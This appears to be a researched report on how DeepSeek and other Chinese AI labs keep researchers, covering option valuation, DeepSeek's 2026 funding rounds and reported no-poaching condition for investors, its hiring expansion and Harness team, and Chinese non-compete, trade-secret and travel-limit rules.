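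## DeepSeek's staff shares and its no-poaching condition for investors

When DeepSeek published its V4 report in April 2026, it still employed about 97% of the people listed in it. The few who had left, including Guo, were among its most experienced researchers in some cases, and Liang Wenfeng changed how he ran the company. He took outside investment, which gave staff options a price that outsiders had agreed to pay, and reportedly made the investors promise not to recruit his staff. He also began hiring far more people than had left.

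### What the 97% measures

Xu and colleagues name about 320 contributors to V4 and mark ten as having left, which gives the 97% retention rate. All ten worked in research and engineering, which has about 270 names on the list, so the retention rate there is closer to 96%.

A retention rate is normally the share of people employed on one date who are still there a year later. The V4 list has no starting date. It leaves out people who quit before contributing to the model, such as Luo Fuli, and includes new arrivals who had hardly had time to leave, such as Cui Tianyi, now head of DeepSeek's products, who joined in March 2026.

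It would be fairer to calculate the departure rate only for people who were at DeepSeek when R1 came out. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* puts the core team at about 150 in early 2025 and the total at over 300 by the release of V4. If all ten people who left came from the original 150, DeepSeek lost about 7% of that team in 15 months. This is twice the rate calculated from the full list, but still low for a company whose researchers were a favourite target of headhunters.

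Two of the R1 paper's 18 core contributors, Guo and Haowei Zhang, have an asterisk in the V4 list. That is a loss of 11%, about three times the rate for research and engineering as a whole. But the other 16 stayed, so DeepSeek kept most of the people who knew how it had trained R1.

The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily counted at least five core researchers who had left DeepSeek since the second half of 2025, according to TechNode. They had worked on base models, reasoning, reading text from images, and models that combine text and images. No team collapsed, but each of DeepSeek's main research groups had only a few dozen people, so one departure could remove much of the experience in a speciality.

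Wang Bingxuan, for example, had worked on DeepSeek's models since the first one when Tencent hired him in late 2025. The asterisk by his name shows that he left DeepSeek, and people familiar with the move confirmed to the Financial Times that he joined Tencent (*DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, April 2026). The article also says that Guo joined ByteDance, making the Financial Times the third newsroom to report his move from its own sources, after LatePost and The Paper.

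People close to DeepSeek's fundraising told the newspaper that only a few researchers had left and that most of the staff were devoted to Liang's approach. The sources had a deal to promote, but the author list supports their claim that few researchers had left.

### Options without an outside price

Options typically make up a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and sometimes most of it. DeepSeek's staff had options, but no outsider had ever paid for a share in the company. Liang funded it from his hedge fund and turned investors away. According to LabIndex, he met some briefly in 2023 and asked them to accept a cap on their returns, but none invested. DeepSeek therefore had to value the options itself, and employees had no way to check the figure.

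This became a bigger problem as rivals went public. By April 2026, Zhipu was worth $58 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange and MiniMax $34 billion, while Moonshot's last funding round had valued it at $18 billion. DeepSeek's employees began to question what their options were worth. A Financial Times source said DeepSeek's cash pay was competitive but the lack of a clear valuation put the company at a disadvantage. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, cites industry estimates that rivals were offering packages worth at least double.

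Liang also considered valuing the shares without new investors, either through a buyback or with a formula based on the company's performance. A buyback would have given staff cash, but DeepSeek would still have set the price, as ByteDance does with Doubao shares. A formula would also have left the price to DeepSeek, and it would not have given staff any cash. Investors who put in their own money have a reason not to overpay, so staff can take their price more seriously.

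In a funding round, the company and the investors agree on what the business is worth before the new money arrives, then divide that value by the number of existing shares to get the share price. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan, which brought its value to about 400 billion, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). That implies the business was worth about 350 billion yuan beforehand and the new investors got about 12.5% of the company.

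Suppose that DeepSeek had 1 billion shares before the round, and that an employee held 10,000 options with an exercise price of 50 yuan. (Both figures are invented.) The valuations reported during 2026 would have changed the employee's gain as follows:

| Valuation | Share price | Gain on 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, first reported in April | 68 yuan | 180,000 yuan |
| $20 billion, reported later in April | 136 yuan | 860,000 yuan |
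| 350 billion yuan, before the new money in June | 350 yuan | 3 million yuan |
| 480 billion yuan, sought in July for a second round | 420 yuan | 3.7 million yuan |

The gain grows almost 17-fold between the first and third rows, which are about two months apart. DeepSeek released V4 in between, but one model can hardly explain so large an increase. The early figures were probably too low, and an internal estimate could have been just as wrong.

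The June price has a weakness too, because Liang, the founder, was the largest buyer and the price also determined the value of his existing stake. He put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. But outsiders put in the other 30 billion, which is enough to make the price credible.

Putting a price on staff options also does not turn them into cash. An industry insider told Liu Xiaojie that DeepSeek probably wanted to let staff cash out their options as well as to price them, and that the move had come too late. No account of the June round mentions staff selling shares. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that DeepSeek plans a stock market listing for early 2027, which may be the staff's best chance to sell.

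DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of the company its employees own, the options' exercise prices and vesting period, or whether it granted more after the round. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, 0.1% of DeepSeek is worth 400 million yuan, about as much as LatePost's sources thought Guo might gain at ByteDance over four years. DeepSeek could now promise ten researchers that much for 1% of the company. When Guo left in March, it could have offered the same shares but could not have shown what they were worth.

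### The terms of the June round

In April, The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise at least $300 million, while the Financial Times' sources expected it to raise a nominal sum, mainly to reassure researchers. By June the total was over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. A few hundred million dollars would have been enough to set a share price. Raising about 25 times as much only makes sense if DeepSeek also wanted to grow quickly and buy far more computing power.

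DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's top AI chips, The Straits Times reported. More chips may also help it keep researchers, since Zhou Chang reportedly left Alibaba for ByteDance because of a chip shortage.

Most investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly. They received no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund of China, which invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell earlier. These terms come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify them, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

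If the terms are as reported, private investors cannot make Liang put products ahead of research. That should help him keep researchers who stayed at DeepSeek for its research. The lock-up is less useful to staff with options, because if investors cannot sell, there will be no sales to set a new share price between funding rounds.

Within weeks, DeepSeek began talks on a second round, which would set a new price for its shares. It suspended the talks in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors during the first round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks later resumed, and in October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion, more than twice the June total, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

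### What investors reportedly promised

The no-poaching condition comes from a single article, Liu Jing's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026), a translation of a piece for the Chinese outlet elsewhere. Liu reported that Liang's most important requirement was that investors, whether companies or venture funds, not poach DeepSeek's people or encourage them to start their own businesses.

Two days later GMT Eight repeated the story, crediting a fundraising outlet affiliated with 36Kr. It added that nobody had independently verified the report and that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had not commented. CNBC also covered the story, according to Ground News' *‘No poaching’ our people, China's AI behemoth DeepSeek reportedly tells investors*. Neither summary names a second source, so the extra coverage doesn't make the claim more certain.

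Liang very probably did ask investors for something like a no-poaching condition. Investors who attended a four-hour online meeting with him in May remembered him saying that the team's stability was more important than money and was DeepSeek's biggest risk. Most of them would also have given up little by agreeing.

It is less clear whether the investors signed anything. GMT Eight reports that Liang set out the requirement at the May meeting and made investment conditional on it. In Liu Jing's account of that meeting, Liang said only that DeepSeek was willing to help other companies, even rival model developers, as long as they did not poach its staff. Liu Jing mentions the broader requirement separately and does not quote a contract. The requirement could be a clause with penalties or just a spoken promise.

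The condition's effect also depends on what "poach" means, because a promise not to approach DeepSeek's staff would not necessarily stop an investor from hiring someone who applied for a job. Guo reportedly left because DeepSeek gave agents low priority, which such a promise would not have changed.

### Whom the condition binds

Only investors can have made the promise, and most of the companies known to have hired DeepSeek's researchers are not among the reported investors:

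| Employer | Researcher hired from DeepSeek | Reported as an investor in June? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Wang Bingxuan | Yes, with 10 billion yuan |
| ByteDance | Guo Daya | No |
| Xiaomi | Luo Fuli | No |
| DeepRoute.ai | Ruan Chong | No |

Even if the condition had existed from the start, it could have prevented only one of these four moves. Alibaba, which had also reportedly tried to hire Guo, was not named as an investor either.

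A no-poaching promise from Tencent, if it made one, would still help DeepSeek, because Tencent had recruited heavily from ByteDance's Seed division. JD, another reported investor, had recruited Alibaba's head of speech research. But Tencent's promise would also help ByteDance, which would have one fewer rival for DeepSeek researchers who want to leave.

The rule against encouraging start-ups matters mainly to the venture funds. They make money by backing well-known researchers, as with Lin Junyang's $2 billion company, and an investor in DeepSeek learns which of its people might be worth backing. HSG, which co-led the investment in Lin's company, stayed out of DeepSeek's June round, so it can still finance DeepSeek researchers who want to leave.

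Neither Liu Jing nor GMT Eight says whether the no-poaching promise covers companies in which DeepSeek's investors own stakes. If it doesn't, this could be a large gap. DeepSeek reportedly preferred funds that had not invested in other large models, but Liu Jing thought it couldn't insist on this because every leading fund had done so. Two of the June investors, Monolith and Zhengxin Valley, had also backed Moonshot, which could recruit from DeepSeek without either fund breaking the promise if such holdings aren't covered. The same would apply to Lin's company, in which Tencent reportedly invested $20 million.

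Even if a Chinese court would enforce the condition, DeepSeek's staff would still have plenty of other possible employers, so better pay and interesting work probably matter more for keeping them.

### Doubling every department

On 25 June 2026, about a week after reports that its funding round had closed, DeepSeek announced that it would "at least double the size of every department". It advertised 33 kinds of job in Beijing and Hangzhou, from deep learning research to administration, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. One required no particular professional background and was open to anyone of "extraordinary abilities" who wanted to help build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reported that DeepSeek posted the openings on several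 social media platforms.

The 150 engineering jobs that followed in September were for people with two to ten years of experience. Before 2025, DeepSeek had almost never hired experienced staff, relying instead on new graduates and former interns. The September jobs were all outside AI research and covered the systems for running models and agents and handling large amounts of data, which DeepSeek needs as its user numbers grow.

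If DeepSeek grows from 300 people to 600, those who were there in early 2025 will make up at most a quarter of the staff. The company will depend less on any one of them, but far more colleagues will want their advice. New engineers can take over running the models, but they cannot quickly learn what Guo or Wang knew about training them. DeepSeek's informal organisation will also be harder to maintain. Liang attended every team's meetings when the company had about 200 people, and he cannot easily do that with 600.

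### Cui Tianyi and the DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek set up its Harness team in March 2026 under Cui, who joined that month. According to Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, he had spent nearly nine years at the American trading firm Jane Street, then four years at TSY Capital, a Hong Kong trading firm he co-founded. He had also won six gold medals in Asian regional programming contests. He was an experienced software engineer but had no known record in training large models.

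In June, Cui wrote that the team was still very short of people and that he was interviewing candidates every day, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek Harness團隊負責人：急缺人才，每天都在面試* (2026). He wanted researchers, engineers and product managers. When a commenter said DeepSeek did not hire foreigners, he replied that it had no such rule but that staff had to be able to work in Chinese.

A harness turns a model's text into actions. If a user asks an agent to fix a program, the harness sends the model the request along with a list of tools it may use. The model might respond with an instruction to open a file. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, and the model proposes a change. The harness makes the change and runs the program's tests, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little damage. If a test fails, the harness sends the error to the model, which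 tries again.

DeepSeek released its harness as open-source software on 13 August. ITHome's *消息称 DeepSeek 将 Harness、Web、App、Platform 团队整合成立“产品部”* reports that every part of it is a plug-in, including the model, the tools, the sandbox and the loop that decides what happens next. A developer can therefore replace DeepSeek's model with a competitor's, or change how the agent works without rewriting the rest.

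The software company Composio compared DeepSeek's harness with Anthropic's Claude Code on 30 office software tasks, using the same model in both, according to 超聚焦. They completed about the same number of tasks, 20 for DeepSeek's harness and 19 for Claude Code. But DeepSeek's harness used about 89,000 tokens per task and Claude Code about 650,000, or roughly 134,000 and just over a million per completed task. A harness can waste tokens by sending the model long tool descriptions and old results at every step, so its design can affect the cost of running an agent even with the same model. The result comes from one set of tools and may not hold for long programming projects.

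On 16 October, Cui confirmed to The Paper that DeepSeek had merged the Harness team with the teams for its website, app and developer platform to form a product department, which he heads. Two weeks later, his team released a prototype called Super-agent, which watches developers' group chats and suggests fixes without being asked, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026).

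### Whether DeepSeek took up Guo's direction

DeepSeek probably decided to invest in agents before Guo left. The Harness team started in March, the month of his departure, and DeepSeek must have begun planning it and recruiting Cui some time before that. These dates do not fit well with what 超聚焦 argued after the product department was formed, that DeepSeek had become the place Guo had once wanted it to be, but a few months too late. The decision may still have come too late to change his mind, since he had reportedly been thinking of leaving since the previous autumn.

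While Guo was still there, DeepSeek was also training V4, its main model, to work as an agent. The team compared two ways of answering 869 questions that required an internet search. In one, the model answered from search results that other software had found. In the other, it worked as an agent and decided what to look up, making about 16 tool calls per question. Xu and colleagues reported that the agent's answers won 62% of the comparisons and lost 18%. DeepSeek was therefore not ignoring agents, although the result doesn't show how many people or chips it assigned to the work.

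Guo specialises in training models and Cui's job is to build a harness, but the commentary also treats these as the same work. The two are related because a model learns to use tools inside some kind of harness, and records of agents at work can become training data. But DeepSeek could have an excellent harness and still give agent training less priority than Guo wanted.

Most of what DeepSeek has announced since Guo left is on Cui's side. It has hired engineers for agent systems, opened its harness to outside developers and created a product department. The June openings included deep learning research, and the Harness team also wanted researchers, so some of the new staff may be training agents. DeepSeek has not announced a research group for training agents, which would be the closest match to the job Guo reportedly took at Seed.

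超聚焦 is right that DeepSeek now takes agents much more seriously as a product. But the evidence that DeepSeek adopted Guo's research direction is weak, and nothing suggests that it did so because he left. Revenue is a simpler explanation, since Claude Code had shown that coding agents could earn billions of dollars a year, and a company preparing for a stock market listing has good reason to want a similar product.

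## Non-compete agreements, trade secrets and travel limits

A Chinese employer can pay a departing researcher to stay away from rivals for up to two years, and it can sue anyone who takes its trade secrets. Neither measure is known to have stopped a major move among these companies, although a non-compete agreement may have delayed Luo Fuli's move to Xiaomi.

### Alibaba's claim against Zhou Chang

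The best-known dispute concerns Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba's Qwen team in mid-2024. According to TechNode (2024), he joined ByteDance that October on a yearly package of at least 10 million yuan, several times his previous pay. More than ten colleagues reportedly went with him. On 13 November, unnamed sources said Alibaba had begun arbitration against him for breaking a non-compete agreement.

The report does not name the arbitration body. It was probably a local labour arbitration commission, because labour disputes in China normally must go through arbitration before a court will hear them. Neither the sum Alibaba wanted nor the outcome is public.

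Alibaba's claim did not keep Zhou out of ByteDance for long. He took over ByteDance's image and video generation in July 2025, although a non-compete of the maximum length would have run until mid-2026. Alibaba may have lost, settled, or won money without getting him to stop work.

### What a non-compete agreement can require

Articles 23 and 24 of the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of China* (2012) set the basic rules for non-competes. An employer may sign one only with senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty to keep its secrets. The agreement can bar them from working for a competitor or starting a competing business for at most two years after they leave. The employer must pay them compensation every month during that time, and an employee who breaks the agreement owes the penalty it specifies.

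The law does not set the amount of compensation. In *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025), the Shanghai government tells employers that an agreement without compensation is unenforceable. Under a Supreme People's Court rule, however, an employee who has kept to an agreement that gives no figure can claim 30% of their average monthly wage over the 12 months before leaving, or the local minimum wage if that is higher.

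Two changes in 2025 made the rules stricter for employers. The first was a new interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, in force since 1 September, which links the validity of a non-compete to the protection of trade secrets (Liu, Pan and Chen, 2026, in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*). An employee who never had access to secrets can ask a court to declare the clause ineffective, and one who knew only a few can have an excessive restriction reduced.

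Three days later, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (2025) published its compliance guidelines, *企业实施竞业限制合规指引*. They recommend that companies:

- pay at least 30% of the previous average wage, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year;
- limit the penalty to five times the total compensation;
- name the competitors that are off limits where possible, and justify any ban that covers the whole country;
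- match the length of the ban to how long the secrets will stay valuable.

The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes, but they give arbitrators and courts a standard for judging an agreement.

### The cost of a year away from rivals

Suppose that a researcher earned 3 million yuan in wages in the year before leaving, or 250,000 a month. (This could be close to Zhou's pay at Alibaba, if ByteDance's offer was about 10 million yuan and roughly tripled it.) Under the guidelines, the company would have to pay at least these amounts:

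| | One-year ban | Two-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of previous wage | 30% | 50% |
| Monthly compensation | 75,000 yuan | 125,000 yuan |
| Total compensation | 900,000 yuan | 3 million yuan |
| Highest recommended penalty | 4.5 million yuan | 15 million yuan |

A one-year ban is cheap for a large company. If all of the nearly 30 people who moved from Seed to Tencent had earned this much, ByteDance could have barred them from working for rivals for a year at a cost of about 27 million yuan. That is roughly 0.5% of its 2026 budget for recruiting specialists and funding research.

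The non-compete costs the researcher much more, 2.1 million yuan compared with staying in the old job. The loss may be larger for someone paid mainly in options, because the guidelines refer only to average wages and a company can argue that gains on options do not count. A researcher with 1 million yuan in wages and 5 million in options might then get 300,000 yuan for the year.

A researcher could still earn more by breaking the agreement. Tencent reportedly offered some Seed staff up to double their pay, or 6 million yuan in this example. After a penalty of 4.5 million, the researcher would keep 1.5 million in the first year, more than the 900,000 paid for complying, and the new employer might cover the penalty. A penalty of this size would hardly matter to someone with an offer of nearly 100 million yuan a year, like the one LatePost attributed to Guo.

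The guidelines let the old employer demand that the person also stop working for the rival, even after the penalty has been paid. This is a more serious threat than the penalty because an order to stop work would deprive the new employer of the person it hired. But the order has to come quickly, since arbitration followed by a court case and an appeal can use up much of a one-year ban.

The guidelines let companies look for breaches by asking former staff to report their new jobs and by checking public information and tip-offs. Research papers are an obvious place to check, which could explain why Luo appeared as an "independent researcher" on a Xiaomi paper, if she was still under a non-compete. ByteDance lists some contributors to its models under internal aliases, which makes such checks harder, although nobody has shown that this is why it uses them.

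### Why Guo could start within weeks

Guo left DeepSeek in March 2026, and by 16 April LatePost had reported that he had joined Seed. The reports of his move do not mention a non-compete, so it is unknown whether he had one.

Guo may never have signed a non-compete agreement. That would be a little surprising, since he was a core researcher on R1 and the law allows companies to restrict senior technical employees. It would be even more surprising that Guo had none if Luo had one with DeepSeek, but the only evidence that she did is the wording of her affiliation on one paper.

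DeepSeek may instead have waived the agreement, perhaps because it had already published most of what Guo knew about R1. Under the guidelines, a company can review a non-compete when the employee leaves and cancel it at no cost before it takes effect. Once the ban has begun, the company and the employee can negotiate an early end to it, and if they fail, the company should pay at least three months' compensation, or 225,000 yuan in the example above. Saving money is an unlikely motive, because even a full year's compensation would have cost DeepSeek little compared with training a model.

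DeepSeek may instead have had an agreement with Guo and not enforced it, or it may have made a claim in private. Alibaba's reported claim against Zhou became public a month after he joined ByteDance, and only through unnamed sources. A formal dispute over Guo would probably have leaked by now, but a quiet settlement might not have.

Guo seems more likely to have had no non-compete agreement, or a waiver from DeepSeek, than to have breached one, because ByteDance had little to gain from a legal fight over someone it could have hired a few months later. DeepSeek also reportedly demanded that its investors not poach its staff, a promise it would have had less need for if its non-competes were strong.

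### Documents, code and skill

Trade-secret law bars every employee from taking or using an employer's secrets for as long as the information stays secret, and it requires no compensation. It does not prevent employees from joining a rival, which a non-compete can do for a limited time even if they take nothing with them.

In China, information is a trade secret only if it is unknown to the public, has commercial value and is protected by confidentiality measures. The labour ministry's guidelines exclude general industry knowledge and anything available from public sources. Under the guidelines, someone who has only the general knowledge and skills of the profession should not be under a non-compete, because they have no secrets to protect.

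For a researcher who leaves an AI laboratory, the distinction would probably work out as follows:

| What the researcher takes | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Copied code or training data | A trade secret, if the company kept it confidential |
| An unpublished setting, remembered | Possibly a trade secret, but its use is hard to prove |
| A published method such as GRPO | Free for anyone to use |
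| Skill at working out why a training run is failing | The researcher's own |

The second row is the most problematic. R1's unusually high clip setting, for example, was not in DeepSeek's original paper. Someone who left DeepSeek before the setting became public could have passed it on, and a rival that then used a similar value could plausibly have said it found the value by experiment. The setting was public by the time Guo reportedly joined Seed, so he was free to use it.

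Knowledge of failures is even harder to police. 氪研社 points out that much of what a laboratory learns stays in people's heads, such as why it cleaned its data in a certain way or abandoned a line of research. A researcher who knows that an approach failed will avoid it at the next company, whatever the contract requires.

### ByteDance's action against leavers

On 1 September 2026, a day after news that ByteDance had raised the price of its Doubao shares, Chinese media reported that the company had sued former employees for allegedly stealing technical secrets. Earlier reports had suggested that the employees had gone to Tencent. The columnist 氪研社, who relayed the news, described the lawsuit as a reminder to departing employees of what they could not take with them.

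ByteDance publishes quarterly disciplinary notices. It dismissed 80 employees in the first quarter, 45 of them for breaches of information security, according to the notice of 30 June, covered in 每日经济新闻's *字节跳动通报：80名员工被辞退* (2026). In one case, a former employee had lent a Feishu account to another former employee, who had joined a competitor and used the account to download confidential information. ByteDance sued both, put them on an industry blacklist and took away options.

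The same notice described four contract workers in human resources who had copied internal data about staff, which ByteDance linked to targeted headhunting.

In its next notice, on 22 September, ByteDance reported 114 dismissals in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网. It handed eight of these people over to the judicial authorities on suspicion of crimes and sued six for seriously harming the company. The notice covers all kinds of misconduct, so these figures do not measure the theft of AI secrets. One employee had used an AI tool to produce more than 100 documents containing confidential information, then copied them and an internal code repository to a personal account. ByteDance considered the case especially serious because the person's team had stressed the confidentiality rules for employees about to leave.

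Neither notice identifies the people in these cases as AI researchers. The cases all involve accounts, files or databases, which leave records that a company can show to a court. None is based only on a skilled employee joining a competitor.

The threat of losing options may deter staff more than the threat of a lawsuit. ByteDance employees can wait years to sell all their options, so they still have a lot to lose after deciding to leave. It is unclear from the coverage whether ByteDance can cancel vested options.

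### Cases that reached a court

ByteDance's best-known AI case concerns sabotage rather than trade secrets. In 2024 it dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for tampering with code to disrupt colleagues' model training, then sued him for 8 million yuan. The court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026). Tian admits interfering with a colleague's program but disputes how much damage he did. He has since founded an AI company that investors valued at $200 million.

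A closer parallel for trade secrets is a Supreme People's Court case about AI fingerprint recognition. The plaintiff could not obtain the defendant's source code, so the comparison was based on how the products functioned (Zhao and Jiang, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). Zhao and Jiang also explain that Chinese courts recognise how hard it is to prove that a secret was copied. Once a company shows that the defendant had access to its secret and that the two versions are substantially similar, the defendant has to disprove the theft.

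This helps companies whose products work in distinctive ways, but it would be less useful against a rival's language model. Two models may both be good at mathematics because both teams used GRPO, a published method. To prove copying, a company would more likely need the training code, or records of a download like those in ByteDance's notices.

Several employees leaving for the same rival is also weak evidence of theft. In February 2026 an American judge dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets by poaching staff, though she allowed xAI to amend its claim. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). American law does not bind Chinese courts, but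 the same reasoning would apply equally well to Seed's losses to Tencent.

### No-poaching promises between companies

DeepSeek's reported condition for investors is a different kind of restraint, because the researchers it affects are not parties to it. Chinese labour law contains little about such arrangements. According to Mayer Brown's *China* (2024), the only restriction after employment that the law expressly regulates is the non-compete, an agreement between employer and employee, who can also agree on other restrictions, such as a promise not to recruit former colleagues.

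Even if an investor such as Tencent had promised not to hire from DeepSeek, a DeepSeek researcher could still resign with 30 days' notice and join it. DeepSeek's claim would then be against the investor, not the researcher. But an investor that kept its promise would turn the researcher away, and the researcher would receive no compensation. The promise could therefore have some of the effect of a non-compete without the legal limits.

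Competition law is the more likely basis for a challenge. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and is strictest about agreements between competitors. Its list of prohibited agreements includes those that divide up markets for sales or raw materials but does not mention hiring, though a general category would let the regulator add no-poaching agreements. How the law would treat DeepSeek's condition is therefore unsettled.

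The answer could differ between investors. Tencent develops its own models and competes with DeepSeek for the same researchers, so a promise from Tencent looks like an agreement between competitors. A venture fund does not train models, so its promise is easier to justify as a way to protect what DeepSeek tells it about its staff. Either way, a promise not to approach DeepSeek's staff, for a fixed period and only while the investor has inside information, would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban on hiring them.

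American experience suggests the concern is real. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other technology companies over promises not to cold-call each other's engineers. The companies settled and gave up the practice. Those promises were mutual, whereas DeepSeek is not reported to have made its investors a similar promise.

### Limits on travel abroad

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was limiting overseas travel by people working on AI at Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Semafor's summary of the report, the rules resemble those for academics and nuclear scientists and are meant to protect Chinese technology in the race with the United States. The summary refers to "AI officials", which suggests senior people, but it does not give their number or ranks.

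Travel limits do not stop moves inside China. A researcher can go from DeepSeek in Hangzhou to ByteDance in Beijing without a passport, and the knowledge stays in the country, as the government wants. Such rules might have stopped people like Hui Binyuan, Qwen's former head of code models, who left for Meta in January 2026.

Bloomberg noted that the travel limits could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep their best engineers. Researchers value conferences and contact with colleagues abroad, and many have family or former classmates in other countries. If the limits apply only to certain employers, staff have a reason to move to one that is not covered, perhaps a domestic rival. If the limits still apply to a person after a job change, moving to another company in China would not help, and the most determined researchers might leave the country before they became senior enough to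 be covered.

The limits could also discourage researchers in the United States from moving to China, because success there might mean losing the freedom to travel.

### Arguments for and against restraints

The best argument for non-competes is that they are easier to enforce than secrecy. A company can find out where a former employee works, but it can rarely prove that a setting in a rival's model came from that person's memory. Morgan Lewis' *Noncompetes in China* (2025) explains that employers also use non-competes to protect their relationships with customers and staff. Without some protection, a laboratory might tell researchers only what they needed to know, which would slow its own work. DeepSeek would find it especially hard to keep letting its small staff work across projects.

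New graduates have little power to refuse a standard contract, and 30% of a wage is poor compensation for missing a year of progress in the field. Both points weaken supporters' further argument that the researcher agreed to the restriction and gets paid for it. A ban on all serious competitors would also rule out almost every similar job, since so few Chinese companies can still afford pre-training.

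Chinese employers have also overused these agreements. *Navigating China's Evolving Non-Compete Landscape* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes years of misuse and inconsistent enforcement before the 2025 changes. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, says in a guide to the new rules that courts had tended to put the company's interests ahead of the worker's freedom to choose a job.

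Restricting job moves also slows the spread of good methods, which engineers take with them when they change companies. California courts refuse to enforce most non-competes, and the state still has several of the world's leading AI companies. But American companies have other tools. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees. Such suits leave people free to move, but the threat of one can deter even a researcher who has taken nothing.

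How long a ban should last depends mostly on how quickly the secrets lose their value. Seed needed eight weeks to improve on the training method DeepSeek had published, so a two-year ban to protect such a method would far outlast the advantage. Plans for an unreleased model can stay valuable for longer, perhaps until the model comes out. For most researchers, a paid break of three to six months would protect nearly everything a company can reasonably call its own, and a longer ban would mainly keep a rival from using the researcher's skill.
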